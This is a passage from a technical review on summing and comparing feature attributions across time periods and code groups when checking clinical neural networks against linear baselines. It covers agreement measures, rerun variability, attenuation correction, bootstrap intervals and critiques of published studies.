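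Absolute totals have the opposite weakness, because they add up noise. Suppose a period contains 100 events that have no real effect, and the network's attributions for them vary randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05. Their absolute total will be about 4, which is larger than most real effects, while their signed total will usually be within 0.5 of zero. A linear baseline with a penalty on its weights gives most codes exactly zero, so absolute totals will make the network seem to rely more than the baseline on any period with many entries, even if it has learned nothing from them. $C_G$ is a useful compromise, since the same noise adds only about 0.4 to it.

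An absolute total also depends on whether the analyst takes absolute values before or after combining related entries. Suppose a linear baseline gives −0.3 to "albumin tested" and +0.5 to "albumin low", and the network gives +0.2 to a single entry that combines them. Both models give the test a net +0.2, but the absolute total is 0.8 for the linear model and 0.2 for the network. This is another reason to add up each event's signed contributions first.

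### Averaging over patients

The order of averaging and taking absolute values matters across patients too. Rocheteau, Liò and Hyland (2021), in *Temporal Pointwise Convolutional Networks for Length of Stay Prediction*, used integrated gradients on a network that predicts how long patients will stay in intensive care. They took absolute values, then averaged over time and then over patients. With this order, a measurement still counts if it lengthens the predicted stay for half the patients and shortens it by about as much for the other half. Averaging first would have given that measurement a score of about zero.

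When the reference is an empty record, it is useful to compute both the average of the absolute values and the absolute value of the average. A yes-or-no feature in the linear baseline then contributes either its weight or nothing, so its sign is the same for every patient and the two results are equal. In the network, a code can raise the predicted risk for some patients and lower it for others, depending on the rest of the record. If the first result is much larger than the second, a single weight cannot reproduce the code's effect in the network, unless noise explains the changes of sign.

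Signed averages can become meaningless when the references are real patients. Suppose the analyst explains every patient in a data set against every other. For both integrated gradients and Shapley values, swapping the patient and the reference reverses the sign of each attribution. The attributions for each pair therefore cancel, and every input's average attribution is exactly zero in any model, so even two models with nothing in common would have identical signed profiles. The analyst can avoid this by averaging absolute values, using an empty reference record, or making a more specific comparison, such as high-risk patients against everyone else.

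Nohara and colleagues measure importance by the variance of an input's attributions across patients instead of their average absolute value. In a linear model with the average patient as reference, this variance is the square of the standardised coefficient (the weight multiplied by the feature's standard deviation), so the ranking matches one that medical statisticians already use. Squaring gives more influence to rare, large attributions. For example, if 1% of patients have a code with a weight of 2, its variance is 0.040, while a code with a weight of 0.3 that half of them have gets 0.023. By average absolute attribution, the common code ranks higher, with 0.15 against 0.04.

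The variance of a group's total is not the sum of its members' variances:

$$\mathrm{Var}(a_i + a_k) = \mathrm{Var}(a_i) + \mathrm{Var}(a_k) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(a_i, a_k)$$

If two inputs tend to push predictions for the same patients in the same direction, their attributions have positive covariance, and the group is more important than it would be if they were uncorrelated. Inputs that push in opposite directions partly cancel. Each code could therefore have the same importance in the network as in the linear baseline, while the importance of the group differs between the two models.

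### Totals, means and shares

A total grows with the number of events. Twelve monthly prescriptions with attributions of 0.05 each add up to 0.6, the same as one cancer diagnosis with an attribution of 0.6. The total is the better measure of how much of the prediction comes from each kind of event. To compare how strongly the model responds to one more entry, the mean per occurrence is better, at 0.05 for the prescription and 0.6 for the diagnosis. Totals also tend to be larger for longer periods, since five years of history usually contain more events than the last month.

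Averaging over patients requires a similar decision about whether to include patients who don't have the code. If 1% of patients have a code with an attribution of 2, its average is 0.02 over all patients and 2 over those who have it. A hypertension code with an attribution of 0.4 that 60% of patients have averages 0.24 over all patients and 0.4 over those who have it. The rare code therefore ranks well below the hypertension code in the first average and well above it in the second.

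When both models cover the same events, dividing by a count scales their totals for a group by the same factor, so the same model still attributes more to that group. The division does, however, affect how much each group contributes to an overall measure of agreement between the two profiles, such as a correlation.

A group's share is its total divided by the sum over all groups. Shares remove differences in overall scale, such as those caused by an overconfident network, but they also remove real differences in how much the models use the record. Because shares must add up to 100%, a change in one group's total also changes every other group's share. Suppose older events have an absolute total of 0.5 in both models, while recent events have 0.5 in the linear baseline and 1.5 in the network. The older events' share is then 50% in the baseline and 25% in the network. It is best to report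 raw totals alongside the shares.

Signed totals are a poor basis for shares because their sum, the denominator, can be close to zero. Groups with totals of +1.0 and −0.9 would have shares of 1,000% and −900%. Even with absolute totals, the shares depend on whether the analyst computes them for each patient and then averages them, or averages the totals first. Suppose one patient has 2.0 from recent events and none from older ones, and another has none from recent events and 0.1 from older ones. Averaging the patients' shares gives 50% to each period. Dividing the combined totals gives recent events 95%, because the second patient's record hardly affected the prediction.

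### Shapley values for whole groups

So far, each group's total has been a sum of individual attributions. Shapley values can instead be computed for the groups directly, by treating each group as a single player. Jullum and colleagues do this with the usual Shapley formula, so all the inputs in a group switch from their reference values to their actual values at once.

Summing the attributions within each group can give a different result from treating each group as a single player. For example, suppose a model outputs $x_1 x_2 x_3$, with all three inputs equal to 1 and a reference of zero. The output stays at 0 until the last input switches to 1. Each input comes last in a third of the possible orders, so each gets 1/3. If inputs 1 and 2 form one group and input 3 the other, the summed values are 2/3 and 1/3. With groups as players, each group comes last in one of the two possible orders,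 so each gets 1/2.

The same reasoning gives a general rule. Suppose an effect appears only when $k$ inputs are all present, and they belong to $q$ different groups, with $m$ of them in group $G$. Summing the individual values gives $G$ $m/k$ of the effect, while computing one value per group gives it $1/q$. When two inputs from different groups interact, both fractions are 1/2. *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (Au, Herbinger and colleagues, 2021) proves a version of this for Shapley values that divide up a model's accuracy. It shows that the two approaches can differ because of interactions among three or more inputs, but not because of two-way interactions between groups.

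Jullum and colleagues measured the difference in simulations with ten normally distributed features, divided into either three or five groups. In linear regression models, adding products of two features from different groups did not increase the difference, but correlation between the features did. In another experiment, they fixed the correlation within groups at 0.87 and varied the correlation between groups. The difference stayed small when the correlation between groups was small, so strong correlation within a group does not by itself make the difference large.

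They also tested models built from cosines. The gap was large when these models included non-linear interactions between pairs of features in different groups, even when all the features were independent. This is puzzling because, with independent features, a term that involves only two of them can create only a two-way interaction, whatever its shape, and two-way interactions should cancel. They estimated each average from 1,000 random samples, so the gap may come from estimation error rather than from the definitions.

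The findings about correlation don't carry over directly to a comparison with a fixed reference input. Jullum and colleagues used the version of Shapley values that fills in missing inputs with values that typically accompany the ones present, and correlation affects the results through that step. With a fixed reference, both approaches give identical group values for a model that is a weighted sum of its inputs, however strongly those inputs correlate.

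Even so, the choice between events and periods as players can affect the linear baseline if its inputs are events rather than features. Suppose a code has a weight of 0.1 for occurring at any time in the past, and a patient has it once in the last year and eleven times before that. If the players are events, each occurrence gets a twelfth of the 0.1, so the older period gets about 0.09. If the players are periods, each period gets 0.05. Using one approach for the baseline and the other for the network would therefore produce different attributions even if the two models were identical.

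Group values take little computation because five groups have only 32 possible combinations, so an analyst can run both models on all of them for every patient. Jullum and colleagues calculate that going from 50 features to five groups reduces the computation by a factor of more than $10^{13}$. Group values also depend less on how thoroughly doctors recorded an illness. If three codes matter only together, splitting one of them into two codes that always occur together changes the summed values but not the group values.

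The disadvantage of group Shapley values is that they do not add up when groups merge. In the example of $x_1 x_2 x_3$, three separate groups get 1/3 each, but merging the first two gives the merged group 1/2, not 2/3. An analyst therefore cannot add monthly values to get yearly ones, or rearrange values for periods into values for code families. Summed individual Shapley values allow both. So do integrated gradients, which give each input 1/3 in this example and the two groups 2/3 and 1/3. When an analyst checks integrated gradients against group Shapley values, the two can therefore differ even if the individual attributions agree.

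Au and colleagues suggest using the difference between the two approaches to measure the higher-order interactions a model has learned between groups. For a network, a large difference would be a sign that it has learned something a weighted sum cannot represent. A difference of zero does not rule out such interactions, because effects of opposite sign can cancel, and an interaction among four inputs leaves no difference if it is divided evenly between two groups.

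### Importance for accuracy

All these totals describe a model's output and take no account of whether the output is right. Group permutation importance measures something else, the group's contribution to accuracy. In the definition Au and colleagues use, $L$ is a measure of error, $Y$ is the true outcome, $X_G$ is the group's inputs and $X_{-G}$ all the others:

$$\mathrm{GPFI}_G = \mathbb{E}\big[L(F(\tilde{X}_G, X_{-G}), Y)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[L(F(X), Y)\big]$$

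Here $\tilde{X}_G$ is a shuffled copy of the group's inputs. To test a time period, we give each patient another patient's entries for that period and measure how much the error increases. Moving the entries together preserves the relationships within the group but breaks its links to the outcome and to the rest of the record. A network could have a large attribution total for a period but a permutation importance near zero if its response to that period is mostly noise. Shuffling belongs with the tests that remove whole groups of inputs, because it changes what the model receives.

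### Aggregation in three clinical models

Published studies of health records use quite different rules for adding up attributions, mostly to find out which conditions affect one network's predictions. Each rule would cause its own problems in a comparison with a linear baseline.

Placido, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *A deep learning algorithm to predict risk of pancreatic cancer*, trained several models on the hospital diagnoses of 6.2 million people in Denmark. To explain the best network, they computed integrated gradients for its prediction of cancer within 36 months. They grouped the histories of patients who developed cancer by whether the cancer was diagnosed 0–6, 6–12, 12–24 or 24–36 months after the prediction, then added up the signed attributions for each diagnosis code within each group. Jaundice, abdominal pain and weight loss were among the top codes when cancer was diagnosed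 within six months. Diabetes contributed more when cancer was diagnosed later.

These periods measure the time from the prediction to the cancer diagnosis, not how long before the prediction an event occurred. A diabetes code recorded ten years before the prediction falls in the 0–6 month group if doctors found the cancer three months after the prediction. The results therefore don't show whether the network relies on old or recent history.

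A linear model with one fixed weight per code could also show the shift from diabetes to jaundice, because patients close to a cancer diagnosis have more jaundice codes. Placido and colleagues trained such a model, a single linear layer that ignores dates and order. It had an AUC of 0.807, against 0.879 for the network. Their aggregation rule could give the two models similar profiles even though only the network receives dates. The signed sums would also hide codes that raise the risk of some patients and lower that of others, and they favour common codes. A patient can also contribute several overlapping histories, all starting from the first diagnosis, so the rule can count an early code many times.

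Zheng, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Pancreatic cancer risk prediction using deep sequential modeling*, avoided the bias towards common codes. Their network used the diagnoses and prescriptions of US veterans. For each history, they ranked the entries by integrated gradients and marked the top 10%. The score of a code $c$ is

$$R_c = \frac{\text{occurrences of } c \text{ in the top 10\% of a history}}{\text{all occurrences of } c}$$

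They calculated this on the 1,000 training histories with the highest predicted risk and the 1,000 with the lowest, because they considered attributions for intermediate predictions less informative. For high-risk patients, high blood pressure and diabetes ranked highest among diagnoses, and the blood pressure drug lisinopril ranked highest among drugs.

A score based on ranks is unaffected by overconfidence, because multiplying all the attributions by a constant leaves their order unchanged. But it ignores their size, so an entry that adds 2 to the logit counts the same as one that adds 0.05 if both are in the top tenth of a patient's history. Some entries are always in the top tenth, even if none had much effect. This is a particular problem for a sparse linear baseline. If only three of a patient's 200 entries have nonzero weights, and all three are positive, the other 17 places in the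 top 20 go to entries tied at zero, and which codes score depends on how the software breaks ties. The network and the baseline may also have different high-risk patients, so a fair comparison would apply both models to the same set of patients, including those with middling risk, where the models may well disagree.

Rao, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *A Transformer-based survival model for prediction of all-cause mortality*, did group events by age. Their network, TRisk, predicts deaths among people with heart failure from 2,639 diagnosis codes, 633 drug codes and 852 procedure codes. When a code occurred several times in a patient's record, they kept only its highest integrated gradients value. They then averaged over patients, including only codes that at least 1% of patients had. Most conditions contributed less the longer ago they first appeared, but cancers still contributed positively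 after more than ten years.

Rao and colleagues interpret this as a lasting association between cancer and mortality. But their rule takes the value from the highest-scoring occurrence and the date from the first one. If a patient's first cancer code is twelve years old and the latest is from last month, the value may come from last month's entry but will count as twelve years old. Some of the apparent influence of old cancers could therefore come from recent treatment or relapse. Dating each value by the entry it came from would separate the two explanations.

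Keeping only the highest value also hides how a model responds to repeated codes, which is one of the more likely ways for a network to differ from a linear baseline with yes-or-no features. In the earlier example of a monthly prescription, the baseline's total of 0.9 came from about 0.53 for the latest prescription and 0.03 for each of the other eleven. Suppose a network gives each of the twelve prescriptions 0.1. Its total is 1.2, larger than the baseline's, but its highest value is 0.1. Under the TRisk rule, the baseline would seem to rely on the drug five times as much as the network does. Noise also distorts the scores. The highest of twelve noisy values is usually well above their average, so codes that recur often will tend to score higher in the network even if they have no effect.

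## Deciding whether two attribution profiles really differ

Two attribution profiles differ somewhat even when they come from copies of the same network trained with different random seeds. To decide whether a network and a linear baseline rely on different inputs, an analyst needs to measure how far apart their profiles are and estimate how far apart they would be by chance.

### Measures of agreement

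*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) proposed several measures for comparing explanations of one model by different methods, and they work equally well for comparing two models. The simplest is top-$k$ overlap. If $T_k(a)$ is the set of the $k$ largest groups in profile $a$, usually by absolute value, the overlap with profile $b$ is

$$\frac{|T_k(a) \cap T_k(b)|}{k}$$

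Top-$k$ overlap ignores the order of the groups within the top $k$, their signs, their sizes, and everything below $k$-th place. Its chance level also depends on $k$. For example, two random rankings of ten groups share half of their top five on average. Sign agreement is stricter because it counts a shared group only if its total has the same sign in both profiles.

Spearman's rank correlation uses all $n$ groups. If $\delta_G$ is the difference between group $G$'s rank in one profile and its rank in the other, and there are no ties, the correlation is

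$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_G \delta_G^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. It ignores the sizes of the totals, so swapping the two groups with the smallest totals lowers it as much as swapping the two with the largest. It also varies widely by chance when there are few groups. For random orders of $n$ groups, its standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{n-1}$, which is 0.5 for five groups.

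Euclidean distance, $\sqrt{\sum_G (a_G - b_G)^2}$, does depend on size. It ignores order, has no upper limit, and mostly reflects the largest groups.

Suppose a linear baseline has totals of 0.60 for heart disease, 0.40 for cancer, 0.05 for drugs, 0.03 for visits and −0.02 for laboratory tests. The table compares it with three possible networks and ranks the groups by absolute value.

| How the network's profile differs | Rank correlation | Top-2 overlap | Top-2 sign agreement | Euclidean distance |
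|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every total is twice as large | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.72 |
| Drugs and laboratory tests swap totals | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Cancer has the opposite sign | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.80 |

The first network is far from the baseline, although it may only be overconfident. The second has the worst rank correlation, although it differs only in groups that hardly matter. The third treats cancer as protective, but this does not show up in either the rank correlation or the overlap.

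In *Can we Agree?*, Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023) tried to solve the problem of trivial groups with a weighted cosine similarity. They multiply the absolute value of each attribution by that feature's average absolute attribution before comparing the lists, so features with small attributions count for little. Because it uses absolute values, this measure also ignores signs.

### Agreement on averages and agreement on cases

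An analyst can compare the two models' average profiles over a whole dataset, or compare their profiles for each patient and then average the distances. These methods can give very different results. Suppose a linear baseline attributes 0.5 to recent events and 0.5 to older ones for each of two patients. The network attributes 1.0 to recent events and nothing to older ones for the first patient, and the reverse for the second. The models' average profiles are identical, but the Euclidean distance between their profiles is 0.71 for each patient.

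Averages usually agree better than single cases because noise that varies from patient to patient shrinks in the average. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue that, under an independence assumption, retraining changes the ranking of features for single cases at least as often as it changes the ranking by average attribution. Averages are better suited to asking what a model relies on in general. Agreement on single cases matters more to a clinician reading one patient's explanation, and comparing cases can also reveal interactions that cancel in the average.

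Case-by-case comparisons of health records can also show agreement simply because both models are given the same codes. If the reference is an empty record, only codes in the patient's record can have nonzero attributions. If a patient has 20 of 2,000 possible codes and none of their attributions is exactly zero, both models will have the same top 20, however differently they weigh the codes. The comparison should therefore include only codes that the patient has.

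### Rerun agreement

A rank correlation of 0.5 between the attributions of a network and a linear baseline has to be judged against rerun agreement, which is how closely attributions match when the same kind of model is retrained. A correlation of 0.5 would suggest a real difference if retrained copies of the network agreed with each other at 0.95, but much less so if they agreed at 0.55.

Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, showed how low rerun agreement can be. They trained 100 small networks on each of three tabular datasets and 20 on a collection of news articles. Within each dataset, the networks received the same data in the same order and differed only in their random initial weights. They kept the networks whose accuracy was within five percentage points of the best. This left 51 networks on one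 dataset and nearly all of them on the others. The networks' predicted probabilities were almost indistinguishable.

Müller and colleagues found large differences between networks' attributions in nearly every case when they measured top-$k$ overlap and sign agreement. Euclidean distances, however, were small for gradient-based attributions on the simpler tabular datasets. One reason may be that they explained probabilities instead of logits, and the gradient of a probability is close to zero when a network is confident. Since the measure can decide the result, it should be chosen before looking at the profiles.

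In *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) trained ten networks to recognise each of nine diagnoses from 871,273 electrocardiograms, starting each network from different initial weights. The mean AUC was above 0.95 for every diagnosis. They applied 12 attribution methods to a separate test set. Attributions from different networks for the same diagnosis had an average Pearson correlation of 0.52, with a standard deviation of 0.14. These were attributions to single time points, and totals over longer stretches of the recording might well agree better.

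Agreement varies widely around this average, from 0.29 for a method called Guided GradCAM to 0.82 for SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. But high agreement is not always a good sign. When Arends and colleagues replaced one network's learned weights with random ones, SmoothGrad's attributions still correlated somewhat with the originals, so some of its consistency seems to come from the shape of the recording rather than from anything the networks learned. Agreement with an untrained network is therefore a useful lower benchmark.

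Agreement between reruns also depends on what changes between them. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks, varying only one source of randomness in each pool. On three tabular datasets, top-$k$ overlap was generally lower when they changed the initial weights than when they changed the order of the training data or which units were randomly switched off during training. An analyst who keeps the same initial weights for every rerun will therefore tend to overestimate rerun agreement.

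Some of the variation may come from the attribution method. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) warns that stability tests often rerun the whole procedure and report a single figure, which mixes differences between models with random error in estimating Shapley values. Caraker and colleagues measured the two separately on a breast cancer dataset with 30 features (435 pairs). Across 20 retrained networks, 87% of the pairs reversed their order of importance more than 10% of the time. Across 20 explanations of one fixed network, each using a different random reference sample, only 11% of the pairs did so, and larger reference samples reduced this to 4%.

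The 87% may be too high, because the reruns also changed which patients were in the test set. For XGBoost models on the same data, keeping the test set fixed reduced the share of unstable pairs from 37% to 23%.

Grouping correlated inputs can help a lot. In simulations by Caraker and colleagues with four groups of strongly correlated features, retraining XGBoost reversed the order of two features 48% of the time when they came from the same group, but less than 2% of the time when they came from different groups.

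The linear baseline also needs to be rerun, each time on a different sample of the training data. Logistic regression with a standard penalty on its weights has a single best solution, so retraining it on the same data gives the same weights, even with a new seed. To see how much the weights depend on the sample, the analyst can retrain the model on bootstrap samples, each made by drawing the same number of patients at random from the training set, with replacement.

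Each rerun should also choose its penalty strength afresh, as the original training did, because this choice can change which inputs rank highest. In *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, Bensmail (2025) fitted 10,000 logistic regressions to distinguish tumours from normal tissue, using 100 penalty strengths on each of 100 splits of the data. Strongly and weakly penalised models differed in average accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points, but they ranked different genes highest. For example, HMGCS2 was among the top 50 genes in 73 of the 100 splits for strongly penalised models, but in none for weakly penalised models.

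### A large comparison across types of model

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana B, 2026) argues that a model's type largely determines its attributions, even among models that make the same predictions. (A hypothesis class is the set of functions that a type of model can represent.) The study trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets, which had between 4 and 856 features, using three random seeds. It then calculated the rank correlation between the SHAP values of every pair of models on the test cases where all five predicted the same label, which were 68.3% of cases on average.

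Across 93,510 comparisons, the average correlation was 0.676 between two tree-based models and 0.415 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression. The correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of all comparisons.

The gap was statistically significant in 23 of the 24 datasets, so it is unlikely to come from only one or two of them. But its reported 95% confidence interval, 0.257 to 0.265, is much too narrow for new datasets. The comparisons come from 9,351 explained cases with ten pairs of models each, and agreement varied more between datasets than within them.

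None of these comparisons involved a neural network, but a separate experiment used a simple one alongside two tree-based models and two linear models (logistic and ridge regression).

| Pair of models | Mean rank correlation | Share below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear–linear | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Tree–tree | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Neural–neural | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear–tree | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Neural–tree | 0.509 | 48.8% |
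| Linear–neural | 0.509 | 46.9% |

On average, a network's attributions had a correlation with a linear model's that was only 0.043 lower than with another network's. The paper gives neither the number of networks nor an interval for these averages, so the difference could easily be chance. Thackshanaramana B acknowledges that the low agreement between networks complicates the argument, and attributes that low agreement to the randomness of training.

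### Correcting for noisy reruns

If the networks and the linear models relied on nearly the same inputs, a network should agree with a linear model better than with another network, because the linear model's attributions contain less noise. The 0.043 is therefore not enough to conclude that they did.

To see why, suppose that a model's attributions consist of a stable part, common to all models of its type, and random noise that is independent from model to model. If $r_{ff}$ is the correlation between two networks, $r_{gg}$ the correlation between two linear models, and $r$ the correlation between the two stable parts, the expected correlation between a network and a linear model is

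$$r_{fg} = r\,\sqrt{r_{ff}\,r_{gg}}$$

With identical stable parts, $r$ is 1, and the expected correlation is $\sqrt{0.552 \times 0.827} \approx 0.68$. The observed 0.509 is well below this. Solving for $r$ gives the standard correction for attenuation, the weakening of a correlation by noise:

$$r = \frac{0.509}{\sqrt{0.827 \times 0.552}} \approx 0.75$$

On this estimate, noise accounts for about half of the apparent disagreement, and a real difference remains.

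The corrected correlation of 0.75 is rough because the data do not fit the formula's assumptions well. The formula is for Pearson correlations from one dataset, but these are averages of rank correlations. The 0.827 is the agreement between two kinds of linear model, not between reruns of one. If reruns of a single linear model agreed perfectly, the corrected correlation would be 0.69. Models trained on the same data may also share some of its quirks, in which case their noise is not independent. This would make the raw correlations too high, but it could push the corrected one in either direction.

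Squared Euclidean distances allow a similar correction with fewer assumptions. Let $D_{fg}$ be the average squared distance between a network's profile and a linear model's, $D_{ff}$ the average between two networks, and $D_{gg}$ the average between two linear models. If the runs are independent, the excess disagreement is

$$E = D_{fg} - \tfrac{1}{2}D_{ff} - \tfrac{1}{2}D_{gg}$$

This excess equals the squared distance between the average network profile and the average linear profile. If $D_{fg}$ is 0.50, $D_{ff}$ is 0.60 and $D_{gg}$ is 0.10, the network is closer to the linear model than to its own retrained copy. But the excess is 0.15, so the average profiles are about 0.39 apart.

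### Does the type of model cause the gap?

Thackshanaramana B calls two models prediction-equivalent if they give the same labels. If one model gives a patient a 51% risk and another gives 99%, they would count as equivalent, although their attributions have to add up to very different totals. The study's models also disagreed on the labels of many cases it left out. Agreement on the selected cases does not guarantee agreement on the mixtures of actual and reference inputs that Shapley values use. The attributions differ because the models compute different functions, so the result does not show that equivalent models have different explanations.

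The study also used different software for the two types of model. It calculated exact values for the trees with TreeSHAP but estimated them by sampling for the logistic regression with KernelSHAP, although the paper derives the exact formula for linear models. The sampling error was small, but the two programs can also differ in output scale and in how they fill in missing inputs. Either difference would lower the agreement between the trees and the regression without affecting the agreement among the trees.

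The study also used LIME, which fits a simple linear model around each case, to explain all the models on five datasets. Agreement among trees hardly changed, at 0.658, while agreement between trees and the regression rose from 0.415 to 0.580, so the gap shrank from 0.261 to 0.078. The paper's explanation is that LIME's linear approximations make all models look more alike. That may be part of it, and the five datasets may also be unusual, but a smaller gap is what one would expect if the mismatch in software had caused some of the original gap.

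The paper presents another experiment as its central result. XGBoost and logistic regression were trained on identical splits of 20 datasets. Two XGBoost models with different seeds had a correlation of exactly 1.000 every time, while the correlation between XGBoost and logistic regression averaged 0.369. Thackshanaramana B concludes that randomness in training explains none of the gap.

However, the study trained its models with default settings, and according to XGBoost's documentation, every tree then uses all the rows and columns of the data, so changing the seed has no effect. Caraker and colleagues confirm that, without random sampling of rows or columns, 50 XGBoost models with different seeds ranked the features identically. The study's perfect agreement probably came from training the same model twice. When Caraker and colleagues trained 50 XGBoost models on different samples of the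 rows, the average agreement between their rankings was only 0.46 on Kendall's $\tau$, a rank correlation that tends to give lower values than Spearman's.

### The theorem about interactions

The paper also offers a theorem to explain why the gap would persist with unlimited data. It defines the agreement gap as

$$\Delta = \rho_{\text{tree–tree}} - \rho_{\text{tree–linear}}$$

where each term is the expected rank correlation between models that predict the same labels. Let $f^*$ be the true relationship between the inputs and the outcome. The theorem's condition is that $f^*$ contains at least one interaction, meaning that the effect of some input $x_i$ depends on another input $x_j$:

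$$\frac{\partial^2 f^*}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j} \not\equiv 0$$

It then states that $\Delta$ is at least some positive constant, no matter how much data the models receive, and that stronger interactions do not make it smaller.

The proof starts from the fact that an input's attribution in a linear model depends only on that input's own value. In a tree-based model that has learned the interaction, the attribution of $x_i$ also depends on $x_j$. With enough data, all tree-based models are supposed to converge to $f^*$, so their attributions converge too. The linear model's attributions cannot match theirs, and in some cases the interaction changes the ranking of the features.

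The basic idea is right, because a strong interaction will make the attributions differ. But the theorem claims more than this.

It states, for instance, that the gap is zero if the data contain no interactions. Suppose risk is high at both very low and very high blood pressure. This involves no interaction, yet a tree-based model can learn it and a model with a single weight for blood pressure cannot, so their attributions will differ. (Yes-or-no features, such as whether a code is present, cannot have curved effects, so the claim is more plausible for them.)

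An interaction also doesn't always change the ranking. Suppose a model has the logit $3H + K + 0.1HK$, where $H$ and $K$ are again heart failure and kidney disease. For a patient with both, the Shapley values against an empty record are 3.05 for heart failure and 1.05 for kidney disease. A linear model with weights close to these will always rank the two codes in the same order.

The paper describes its condition as mild because virtually every real table of data has correlated features. But features can be correlated without interacting. For example, two diagnoses can nearly always occur together and still have purely additive effects on risk.

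In the paper's table, the average correlation between large tree-based models and large neural networks was 0.509, the same as between networks and linear models. This is the result hardest to reconcile with the theorem, which makes an exception for types of model that can approximate the same functions. Those should have no lasting gap, and large tree-based models and large networks can both approximate almost any function. Limited data, noisy training or differences in attribution software must explain much of the disagreement between them, and could explain some of the disagreement with linear models too.

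### An interval for the excess disagreement

A practical test should allow for both random seeds and the choice of training patients. One way to do this is as follows.

1. Fix the test patients, groups, reference input, output scale and attribution method. Then explain one network several times to check that random error in the attributions is small.
2. On the full training set, train the linear baseline and several networks with different initial weights. Average the networks' profiles and subtract the linear profile. The sum of the squared differences over all groups is the first estimate of the excess, $\hat{E}$.
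3. Draw about 100 bootstrap samples of the training patients. On each one, repeat the whole of step 2, with the same number of networks and a fresh choice of penalty for the linear baseline.
4. Find the range that contains the middle 95% of the bootstrap estimates, from $q_{\text{low}}$ to $q_{\text{high}}$. The interval for the excess runs from $2\hat{E} - q_{\text{high}}$ to $2\hat{E} - q_{\text{low}}$.

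The reflection in the last step is necessary because squaring makes noise in either direction positive, so all the estimates tend to be too high. For example, if $\hat{E}$ is 0.20 and the middle 95% of the bootstrap estimates runs from 0.15 to 0.38, the reflected interval is 0.02 to 0.25. This is evidence of a real difference, though possibly a small one.

A bootstrap sample contains some patients more than once. When cross-validation sets the linear baseline's penalty, all copies of a patient must be in the same fold. Otherwise the model will be tested on patients it was trained on, and the penalty will tend to be too weak.

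The squared total does not show which groups differ. To find out, the analyst can estimate an interval for each group from how its difference varies across the bootstrap samples. If the difference for recent events is 0.40 and its standard deviation across the samples is 0.15, a rough 95% interval is 0.10 to 0.70. Dividing the 0.15 by the square root of the number of samples would be a mistake. All the samples come from the same patients, so drawing more of them gives a better estimate of the uncertainty but does not reduce it. With 20 groups, about one interval will exclude zero by chance even if the models do not differ.

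Looking at each network before averaging also helps, because an average over networks that disagree may not describe any of them. Bensmail trained a deep network on the tumour data with many seeds and found that most copies agreed on the direction of their attributions, while a minority reversed it.

Training several hundred networks is realistic for small tabular models but not for large ones. A version that needs less compute trains about ten networks on the full data and uses bootstrap samples only for the linear baseline. Its interval leaves out the effect of the training sample on the network, so it will usually be too narrow. The ten networks form 45 pairs, but these provide less information than 45 independent pairs would because each network appears in nine of them, so any resampling should draw whole networks, not pairs.

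If the interval includes zero, the two models may still rely on different inputs. Its upper end gives a rough limit on how large the difference could be. With few networks or few patients, that limit may be too high to be very useful.

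## What published comparisons have found

Researchers have compared the inputs that neural networks and linear models rely on in studies of health records, text and stock returns. Most of this work dates from 2018 to 2020, so its networks are older than those now in use. Little of it applies the same attribution method to both models. The results range from close agreement to less overlap than chance would produce, partly because the studies used different methods.

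### Ranked lists of clinical predictors

The simplest approach puts two lists of important features side by side. In *Interpretable clinical prediction via attention-based neural network*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2020) predicted which of 736 heart failure patients would return to hospital within a year, using 105 features such as blood pressure, laboratory results, heart measurements and drugs. Over ten repetitions, their network had an average AUC of 0.691 and logistic regression had 0.684, a negligible difference given the standard deviation of about 0.04 between repetitions. But the two models' top-ten lists shared only three features: NT-proBNP (a blood marker of strain on the heart), systolic blood pressure and platelet count.

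The two models reached the same accuracy, and their lists of ten features share three entries, which is more than chance would usually produce. Two random lists of ten from 105 features share about one entry on average, and they share three or more only about 5% of the time. The limited overlap therefore doesn't show that the models relied on different evidence.

The lists also rank different quantities. Chen and colleagues ranked the regression's features by the absolute size of their coefficients. Their network computes an attention weight for each feature, multiplies the feature by that weight, and passes the products to further layers. They ranked the network's features by the number of patients for whom the feature's attention weight was among the ten largest. Later layers can cancel a large attention weight or amplify a small one, so this count does not measure how much a feature changes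 the prediction. The lower places on the network's list are also less certain, because NT-proBNP was in the top ten for all 736 patients, but platelet count, in tenth place, was there for only 126.

Correlated features may explain more of the mismatch. The network's list includes three ultrasound measurements of the heart that are missing from the regression's list, and Chen and colleagues present these as risk factors that the regression did not identify. They may be right, but the data contain several related measurements of the heart's chambers, and a regression can spread its weight over all of them so that none ranks in the top ten.

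They also describe the network as statistically better than the regression, but their test compares the two models' predicted labels with each other, not with what happened to the patients. It shows that the models predicted different return rates, but it can't show which model was right.

A stroke study from the same year found closer agreement. Zihni, Madai and colleagues (2020), in *Opening the black box of artificial intelligence for clinical decision support*, used seven features of 314 patients to predict which of them would be dead or at least moderately disabled three months later. Logistic regression, a tree-based model and a small neural network all had AUCs of roughly 0.8, and all ranked age and initial stroke severity among the most important features. The order of the weaker features varied between models.

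Zihni and colleagues also measured importance differently for each type of model. They used coefficients for the regressions, Shapley values for the trees, and, for the network, deep Taylor decomposition, which passes the output back through the layers to the inputs. The top features still matched across models, but the task made this likely. Earlier research had established age and severity as the main predictors of recovery. The seven features were only weakly correlated, so few could substitute for one another. Because the researchers balanced good and bad outcomes before training, each training set held only about 140 patients, which is too few for a network to learn much about interactions.

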